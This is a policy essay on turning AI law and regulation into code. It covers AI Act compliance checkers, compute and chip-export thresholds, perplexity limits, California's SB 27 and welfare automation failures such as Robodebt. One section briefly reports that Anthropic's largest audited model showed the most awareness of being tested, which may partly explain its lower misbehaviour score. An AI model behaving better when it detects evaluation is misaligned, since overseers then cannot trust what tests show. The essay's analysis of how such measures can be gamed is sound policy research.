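Some of the other criteria need more than a declared number. One concerns how many of a chatbot's answers people should review to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If that means a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 randomly chosen answers are enough. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, reviewers need about 370 of the 12,000 answers the chatbot gave each day. Its owners reviewed 50, which Paul and Nandy call far short. That description fits a requirement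 of 370 much better than one of 59.

The bias test measures eight features of the chatbot's answers, such as how strongly it recommends something, and varies only the apparent age, income, region or gender of the person asking. The system passes if none of the features differs significantly between groups. A small test is less likely to detect a real difference, so a provider can improve its chances of passing by asking fewer questions. The criterion needs a minimum sample size as well as a declared significance level.

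### The comparison with a manual audit

Paul and Nandy compared their software with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers on two AI systems. The first was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and counted as high-risk under the part of the Act on creditworthiness. The second wrote marketing copy. The software reproduced all of the audit's findings, eight for the chatbot and four for the marketing system. It also reduced the work on the chatbot from 72 hours to 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software had flagged.

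This is encouraging, particularly because most of the remaining time went on judgement rather than collecting evidence. However, the test covered only two systems, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the "failures" depend on their own reading of the Act. They had identified seven gaps between Articles 8 to 15 and the way generative AI works, and designed the criteria to fill them. The audit's eight findings for the chatbot cover all seven gaps, one of them twice. This close match suggests that the auditors and the software shared an interpretation. If so, we can't tell from their agreement whether a court or regulator would accept that interpretation.

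Paul and Nandy don't report how long it took to write and adapt the criteria, or whether they finished them before seeing the audit's results. A stronger test would give the finished software to companies whose auditors had never seen the criteria, and would count false alarms as well as missed findings.

A more basic problem is that the software applied high-risk criteria to the copywriter without the condition that the system be high-risk. Paul and Nandy class the copywriter as a limited-risk system, yet three of the four findings about it cite Articles 10, 11 and 15, which contain requirements for high-risk systems. Those three may be sensible engineering criticisms, but on that classification they aren't breaches of those articles. Only the fourth, a failure to mark the output as AI-generated, concerns a duty that applies to the copywriter. The software depends on someone having already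 classified the system correctly.

Most of the questionnaires try to classify an AI system, so a user could run one first and use its answer to decide which duties Governance-as-Code should check. If that answer were wrong, Governance-as-Code would apply the wrong criteria, and even a perfect score would not show that the system met the duties that actually apply to it.

### When the high-risk duties begin

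The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk requirements, which Paul and Nandy say take full effect on 2 August 2026. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Two of the three findings that Paul and Nandy say trigger penalties, those on human oversight and risk management, therefore concern duties that don't yet apply.

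The third concerns marking AI-generated content, and that duty does apply. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Changing a date in a program is easy, but the amendment also changed the treatment of older high-risk systems. In simplified form, the rule is now:

```
start(S) =
    2 December 2027    if S is high-risk under Annex III
    2 August 2028      if S is high-risk under Annex I

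duties_apply(S, today) =
    today >= start(S)                              # arithmetic
    and (S reached the market on or after start(S) # arithmetic
         or S's design has changed
            significantly since start(S))          # judgement
```

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender whose chatbot is already on the market may never have to comply if the chatbot's design doesn't change. If the lender rebuilds the chatbot's document collection every week, Governance-as-Code can detect each rebuild, but somebody still has to decide whether the rebuilds legally count as a significant change of design.

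Checkers from 2025 also need new questions because the amendment banned certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The amendment also softened the duty to train staff about AI.

The shortage of official standards that contributed to the delay also affects the robustness formula. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The other standards are still in development, so a provider that uses Paul and Nandy's formula has to set its own minimum level of robustness.

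### Evidence that another computer can read

An auditor can make little use of even a well-chosen threshold without knowing where it came from. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) propose a common file format for recording this information. Their format adds 16 fields for AI to OSCAL, a format from the US standards agency NIST that cloud companies use to document their security for the US government. The new fields include the measure, the threshold, the reason for it, and whether a failure should produce a log entry, a warning or a halt. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the accompanying software.

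One example tests for gender bias in credit scoring. It divides one sex's rate of favourable outcomes by the other's and requires a ratio of at least 0.80. The field that records the reason for this threshold cites the "four-fifths rule", a 1978 guideline from the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. An auditor can therefore see that a European credit check relies on an American hiring guideline and ask whether that is appropriate, which few people would think to do if the number appeared alone in a program.

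The same example shows that checking the format doesn't establish whether the results are correct. The results table gives a gender ratio of 0.818, which passes. The text gives favourable rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men and a ratio of 0.787, which fails. The two ratios may come from different subsets of the data, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The software confirmed that its output files followed the official format, but either ratio would pass that check. A second program that recalculated the ratio from the underlying data could show which is right.

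Most of this work is still at an early stage. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for putting AI principles into practice and found many designs and prototypes but few evaluations in realistic production settings.

### Declared choices and false confidence

Paul and Nandy's best argument is that somebody has to interpret "appropriate levels" in any audit, and a human auditor may do so without writing down a number. A provider that declares a threshold and its source may still have chosen badly, but a bad choice is easier to find. A regulator can object to the threshold, compare it with those of other providers, and recalculate the result under a stricter one. If a court later rejects the threshold, an engineer can change it without rewriting the program.

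People who see only a checker's result may trust it too much. Tao and colleagues warn that current checkers may create a "false sense of compliance", and Paul and Nandy name "misplaced confidence" as the main risk of their own system. A manager who sees 43 passes is unlikely to check the records to see why the threshold was 90%. The risk is greatest where the provider chooses the threshold, runs the test and reports the outcome, since a careless or dishonest provider can record a plausible reason for a lenient threshold.

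I think the case for declaring the choices is stronger, provided that the software reports its results accurately. "Passed all 43 criteria at thresholds chosen by the provider; risk classification not checked" is clumsy but true, whereas "compliant with the AI Act" is a legal conclusion that the software can't support. Regulators could help by publishing minimum thresholds and worked test cases, so that providers would no longer set the most consequential numbers themselves.

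The wording of a message doesn't help if no person reads it, as in the fully automatic arrangement that Marino and Lane imagine. One program, the Inspector, looks for violations and another, the Mechanic, repairs them, and they repeat this until the Inspector finds none. If the Inspector mistakenly passes 5% of non-compliant systems, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of ten failed repairs is about 40%.

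Marino and Lane recognise that a weak Inspector could approve inadequate repairs, and suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer runs the Mechanic. They also concede that their whole programme is at risk if compliance has real grey areas. "Appropriate levels" is currently one such area, and an Inspector could return an answer only by treating someone's declared number as the law.

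## How numerical thresholds for AI have performed in force

Compute thresholds avoid one difficulty with "appropriate levels" because lawmakers have already chosen the number. Their record shows how well such a number works once it is law.

### From an interim figure to state law

An executive order by President Biden introduced the figure of 10^26 operations into US policy in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models with tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as designing biological weapons or attacking computer networks. Officials had no agreed test for that ability. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23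 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the order targeted the next generation of models. The first model to exceed the threshold was Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. President Trump had revoked the order the month before, and the Commerce Department had never replaced the interim figure.

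California, New York and Illinois then wrote the same number into statute, and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, repeats it. California reviews its definition every year, but only the legislature can change it. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold of 10^25 without a new Act.

### Strong models below the line

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train is the clearest evidence so far that the threshold misses models its drafters wanted to cover. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that get more capability from the same computation. 机器之心 reported that he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above 10^26 operations, even with no limit on the pace of its research. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important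 resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data need so much of it.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the word "most" in the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models exceeding the threshold, and guesses that those below it include several versions of Claude Opus 4. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California law. But the duty to publish a report on a new model applies only to frontier models, so a model that advances the state of the art with 8 × 10^25 operations needs no report.

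This is a proxy error, not an encoding error, because a judge who knew such a model's total computation and read the statute carefully would reach the same answer as a program. Many outsiders overestimated the computation, and might therefore have classified some of these models as the drafters would have wanted.

The threshold will also cover models that nobody had in mind when it was set. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The projection relies on outsiders' estimates of computation, which were too high for Anthropic and may be too high for other developers. Even so, many of the models above the threshold in 2030 will probably be ordinary for their time.

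A fixed computation threshold goes out of date quickly when training methods improve. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 cut the necessary computation by a factor of about three. If computation needs fell that much every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below the EU's threshold.

### Should the line be 10^25?

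Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. AB 1, a bill introduced in California on 7 December, would do so. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill in *RTFB*, a close reading of its text, and notes that it would also add independent evaluators inside the companies and stronger enforcement.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected on 30 November to the proposed lower threshold of 10^25 operations. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the resulting costs more easily than small firms and independent developers could (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). According to the article, leading models are at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

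Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure weakened the second point. The gap is less than tenfold for most of the company's 2026 models, and some of those models were at the frontier. The point about costs is harder to dismiss. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 10^26 run, a 10^25 run would take about 6.9 million accelerator-hours and cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that, but the cost of audits and incident reporting doesn't fall in proportion to a company's size.

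California now limits the heavier duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. Such a limit would answer much of this objection, although a start-up with little revenue would escape the duties however powerful its model. Which companies the law covers is still unsettled in practice, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, lists this among the decisions that will shape the law's effects for years.

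Center for Data Innovation would give up fixed numbers. It wants Congress to direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The main alternatives divide the work between machines and people differently:

| Basis for coverage | What a program could check | What people would still judge |
|---|---|---|
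| Annual revenue | whether the accounts show more than $500 million | which affiliated companies to include |
| Score on capability tests | whether the score exceeds a limit | which tests indicate danger, and whether the testers got the model's best performance |
| Comparison with the most advanced models | the model's rank on agreed tests | how close is close enough |
| Definition that a regulator updates | whichever test is current | when to change it, and to what |

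A capability test comes closer to the purpose of these laws, but it gives developers less warning. A company can add up the operations in a training plan before training starts, but it can only forecast a test score. If the test compared its model with rivals' models, the company would also have to forecast their scores.

The EU combines a numerical threshold with judgement. The Commission hears rebuttals from providers whose models were trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and it can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it. The American state laws have no comparable way to cover a capable model trained with little computation.

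### Export controls on chips

The United States has more experience of numerical tests in its controls on chip exports, which are meant to keep the best AI accelerators out of China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, required a licence for chips that passed a test with two conditions:

```
controlled_2022 =
    connection speed to other chips >= 600 gigabytes a second
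    and operations per second (in trillions)
        × bits per number >= 4800
```

Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip maker from changing the result just by quoting a different number format. A chip that does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both. California's threshold has no such adjustment, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training can double the number of operations counted for the same chips and running time. Nesov suggests that outsiders overestimated the operations used to train Claude partly because they assumed the 8-bit format.

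Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a connection speed of exactly 600, so the rule covered it. About a month later, Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same computing speed but slower connections. Nvidia did the same with the newer H100.

| Chip | Operations × bits | Connection speed (GB/s) | Controlled in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no |
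| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no |

The Bureau had expected slow connections to make a chip much less useful for training large models. Engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek worked around the H800's slow connections and trained the V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of these chips. The regulated chipmaker could produce this proxy error on purpose because it chose the specifications that the rule measured.

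In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the condition about connections. It named the product of speed and bits "total processing performance", or TPP, and added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could have built a powerful machine from many small chips, each below the TPP limit.

```
strict_tier =
    TPP >= 4800
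    or (TPP >= 1600 and density >= 5.92)

lighter_tier =
    (2400 <= TPP < 4800 and 1.6 <= density < 5.92)
    or (TPP >= 1600 and 3.2 <= density < 5.92)
```

The new rule caught the A800 and the H800. Within weeks, reports described three more Nvidia chips for China:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Limit that it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400, and density of 3.2 |
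| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.3 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20 had about 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, which neither formula measured. When a model generates text for a single user, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token. The H20 was therefore well suited to running models for customers and to the part of reinforcement learning in which a model produces its attempts.

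In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, citing the speed of the chip's memory and connections, but a few months later it agreed to grant licences. In January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some stronger chips, provided that their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800, is well below both limits. Sellers must also meet conditions including independent testing in the United States and a limit on the volume sold to China relative to American sales.

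A program can calculate TPP and density from a data sheet if it uses the right figures. The rule uses the speed for ordinary "dense" calculations, but Nvidia often also quotes a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros. A program that used the higher figure for the H20 would get a TPP of 4,736, and this measurement error would put the chip in the lighter tier. People still have to decide whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres, an exception that matters below a TPP of 4,800, and whether the buyer is who it claims to be. Since January 2026, a chip with a low enough score has been able to qualify for case-by-case review, but the outcome of that review also depends on human judgement.

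### Perplexity as a limit

Operation counts and chip specifications both measure what goes into a model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes measuring the result of pretraining instead. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

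Here are two models predicting the same four tokens, with logarithms to base 2:

| Token | Model A's probability | −log₂ | Model B's probability | −log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Loss (average) | | 1.75 | | 1.25 |
| Perplexity | | 2^1.75 ≈ 3.4 | | 2^1.25 ≈ 2.4 |

Model B is better. It is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.4 equally likely tokens.

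OpenAI's figures are losses on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced major results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to observe common limits until they understand AI behaviour better, and he would use perplexity and other measurements to set them.

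Such a limit could bind soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under three months at the new rate, compared with about a year and a half at the old one.

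Kaplan's first objection is that perplexity doesn't register what happens after pretraining. He uses OpenAI's own losses, alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Allowed if loss must stay above 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | yes |
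| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | no |

The limit of 0.89 is an illustration, but any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would stop GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's level would therefore have let through most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

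A cap on perplexity could still slow AI progress somewhat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress.

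Perplexity is also easy to make worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that quickly, but a less obvious version might assign a probability of one in a million to a word that makes up 1% of the test text. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, that would raise the loss by about 0.13, nearly the whole gap between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model.

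A developer near a perplexity limit has an incentive to make its model look worse, whereas the usual worry with benchmarks is that developers train on the answers to get a better score. Kaplan argues that looking worse on perplexity costs almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss. A developer could change the end of the training schedule or add a second training objective, then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Making a finished model score badly on capability tests is more expensive, because the company has to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

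Comparing models from different companies takes more work than comparing two of OpenAI's. O’Shei (2026) notes in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the figure depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 400 bits. If one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses are 2.0 and 1.6 bits per token. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.4 bits per character for both. The figure also depends on the test text, so Anthropic's 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared dataset.

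A program could calculate the loss and compare it with a limit, given a sealed test text and access to the pretrained model. People would have to judge whether the developer had deliberately weakened the model, and whether an unusual training method was an honest improvement or a way around the test. They would also have to decide where pretraining ends, since Kaplan warns that developers could move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. The loss would not show whether researchers understand AI behaviour well enough to lift the limit.

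Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining could make AI less safe by pushing developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, where a faulty reward can teach bad behaviour. 机器之心 reported that misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest in Anthropic's automated audits of four related models. Four models are weak evidence, and the largest also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its lower score.

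Larsen and colleagues also worry about gaming but still support a perplexity limit as part of a larger scheme. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan prefers to base limits on a combination of capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Each needs more judgement than a loss calculation.

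### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate how companies divide their computing among activities. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with the attorney general's support. Large frontier developers would have to report each month how much computing they use to reduce risks, do research and development, and serve customers, and these reports would be subject to independent verification, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would also cap the computing used to build more capable systems. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could set limits, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

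Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Quarterly adjustment would avoid one weakness of the 10^26 threshold, which has not changed since 2023. The bill is only a proposal, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Anthropic already publishes a snapshot of its compute allocation, so at least one company can produce such figures.

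Suppose the office capped research and development at 35% of a company's computing. The share is simple to calculate once every job has a label:

| Million accelerator-hours in a month | Original | After relabelling | After adding customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 40 | 34 | 40 |
| Reducing risks | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Serving customers | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Research share | 40% | 34% | 34.8% |
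| Within the cap? | no | yes | yes |

In the second column, the company has moved 6 million hours of work into the category for reducing risks. Some of that might be fair, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a verifier would have to decide which label fits. In the third column, the labels are accurate and the company does exactly as much research as before, but it has rented more chips for customers. A cap on the share lets research grow with the business, so a regulator who wanted to slow research in absolute terms would have to limit the hours as well.

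As with Dean and Larsen's logs, software could check the totals and the percentage but not the labels. Measurement error would also matter near the cap. With the 6% margin that Dean and Larsen hope auditors can achieve, a reported share of 34% could mean a true share of 36%. The office would also need a way to decide which five laboratories are moving fastest, which would require measuring capability, the problem the compute threshold was supposed to avoid.

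## When code and legal text disagree: government systems, courts and the choice of which prevails

If California enacted a cap like the one in SB 27, software would have to apply it, and the software's results would eventually differ from what the statute requires. Governments have already had this problem with welfare payments. In several cases the code prevailed over the law for years, although no judge would have said it should.

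### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11. A program compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax office records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the program spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered.

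Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

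| | Income per fortnight on benefits | Benefit due | Benefit paid | Overpayment over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$0 | A$500 | A$500 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$500 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the program calculates a debt of A$5,850. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so test cases that included only steady earners would not have revealed the fault. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, notes that government departments already held data contradicting the assumption that people on benefits have stable incomes.

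This is better described as an encoding error than a measurement error, because the program applied a different test from the one in the statute. It calculated fortnightly income from the tax office's annual figure, a step that no provision of the law authorised. Even if the annual figure was accurate, this step produced the wrong income for each fortnight.

The program also reversed the burden of proof. Joel Townsend, a lawyer who has written on the scheme, told the Australian legal magazine LSJ that the welfare agency Centrelink had to be satisfied that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure can't establish. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. This resembles the foundling problem in the British Nationality Act program, which treated a lack of information as proof against the child.

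The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. That month the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people with a debt, and the Federal Court made an order in her favour. The order described a debt decision based on averaging as legally irrational, because there was no evidence that could support it. Because the government conceded, the court did not have to hear a full defence of the scheme.

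The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Carney's larger total of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people includes debts that the government wrote off. Repayments, write-offs and settlements have cost A$2.4 billion so far. The Federal Court approved the latest settlement, with a further A$475 million in compensation, on 23 June 2026, more than six years after the Amato order.

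The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard from 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Royal commissions are Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). A sealed chapter of its report referred several people for civil or criminal action. According to the report summary, averaging as the department used it did not give accurate results or comply with the rules on income.

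### Why appeals didn't stop it

People could appeal a Robodebt debt to a tribunal for free. The tribunal could replace the department's decision with its own, so in principle the legal text always prevailed over the code. In practice, only about 400 of the 794,000 debts, or one in 2,000, got that far. Carney blames the compulsory internal reviews that came first, among other obstacles.

The tribunal ruled against the scheme in around 210 cases, and the department never appealed. An appeal would have led to a public hearing, and a loss there could have invalidated every debt. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish its reasons, so the department could accept a loss in one case and keep sending the same letters to everyone else. In some cases it also avoided or delayed making a formal final decision, which left people with nothing to appeal against.

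The automated system's speed made these problems worse. Officials had calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, but the system raised 20,000 a week. A tribunal that corrected one case a day could not keep up. Individual appeals can protect people from a faulty program only if a ruling in one case leads someone to change the program.

Officials may decide that a program would cost too much to fix even when they accept that it conflicts with the law. British tribunals and courts criticised the way Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, assigned earnings to monthly periods. Carney reports that the government refused to redesign the system, partly on grounds of cost. Australian officials responded better to a similar ruling in 2024 and suspended recovery of the affected debts.

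### Colorado's rules and a missed amendment

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, describes an earlier American case that involved many small mistakes rather than one large one. In 2004 Colorado introduced a computer system to decide who qualified for food assistance, Medicaid and other benefits. By 2007 its programmers had entered more than 900 incorrect rules, and the system had made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that weren't in the law.

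The count of 900 rules doesn't give an error rate, because it doesn't show how many rules were correct. Citron's main objection didn't depend on the rate. American agencies normally have to publish a new rule and invite comments before adopting it, but a programmer who enters the wrong income limit changes the rule for everyone who applies without giving the public a chance to object. Citron wanted agencies to keep audit trails, test their systems and release the source code so that people could find such changes.

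Code can also become wrong when nobody touches it. Australian job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other required tasks can lose their benefits under a system called the Targeted Compliance Framework. Until April 2022 the law said that if a person had no reasonable excuse for persistent failures, the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains. For cancellations, the change looks like this:

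```
# until April 2022
cancel = persistent_failures                          # classification
         and not reasonable_excuse                    # judgement

# from April 2022
cancel = persistent_failures                          # classification
         and not reasonable_excuse                    # judgement
         and an official decides that
             cancellation is appropriate              # judgement
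```

Nobody added the last condition to the system, so when an official recorded that someone had no reasonable excuse, the computer still cancelled the payment at once. The amendment was meant for people such as job seekers who miss a morning appointment but turn up later the same day. The agencies told the Ombudsman that they had made no changes because the amendment was supposed "to better reflect existing practice and procedures".

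964 people lost their payments this way before the responsible department paused the cancellations in July 2024. After that pause, the system wrongly cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a related provision. The department's quality checks hadn't found the error. A simple test in which an official finds no excuse but decides that cancellation would be too harsh would have revealed it, because the system had nowhere to enter that decision.

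A later review by the accounting firm Deloitte concluded more broadly that the system had become increasingly unstable and that nobody could give assurance that its decisions were sound. Even so, Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported on 20 October 2026 that some of the suspended penalties would resume the following week. The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving staff training, but welfare advocates said it had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

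The same thing could happen with AI laws. The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act changed both dates and conditions, so an agency that updated only the dates in its software would have code that was no longer correct.

### When a computer's output is a decision

To challenge an official decision in court or before a tribunal, a person generally has to show that a decision was made. Automated letters can make this difficult, as in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax official entered information into a computer system, which produced a letter stating that the tax office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by a certain date. He paid on time. The tax office later said it had never agreed to waive the rest of the interest.

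A majority of the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. It held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion, but no official had reached one about waiving the interest, so there was no decision to waive it. Justice Kerr, dissenting, warned that requiring a mental process would not fit a world in which computers produce more and more official outcomes. He also thought people should be able to rely on what the government tells them.

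The majority's approach protects public money from software mistakes, but it puts the risk on the person who receives the letter. It also makes a fully automated result harder to challenge, since a computer has no mental process. Parliament can avoid that problem by statute. Under Australian social security law, for example, a decision made by an authorised computer program counts as the decision of the department's head. This makes a named official responsible for the result but does not make the result lawful, as the Ombudsman's finding on the cancelled payments confirms.

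The High Court of Australia had set another limit in an earlier case, holding that a reviewable decision is normally one that is "final or operative and determinative". Carney gives the example of an algorithm that assigns unemployed people to different levels of employment support. They can lose their payments if they don't meet the conditions of their level, but they can't appeal against the assignment because it doesn't count as final.

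A chip that stops a training run would raise both questions. The chip reaches no conclusion in the majority's sense, and each operation it blocks may be one of thousands. A law that relied on such chips should state that a block counts as a named agency's decision, so the developer knows whom to challenge.

### Disclosure rules and reforms up to 2026

People also need to know that a program was involved and how it worked. France has some of the strongest rules on this. Under a 2016 law, when a public body bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm, it must say so. If the person asks, the body must explain which data the algorithm used, how it weighted them and how much it contributed to the decision. Larger bodies must also publish online the rules behind their main algorithms. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it lacks the required notice.

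In 2018, France's Constitutional Council also ruled that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control, because nobody could then explain the decision in detail. Publication has already proved useful, since the Catala team found the missing exception in the family-benefits simulator by reading its public code.

The report of Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended similar openness. It called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations fully or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. But it rejected a further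 proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. That secrecy had helped to hide how Robodebt worked.

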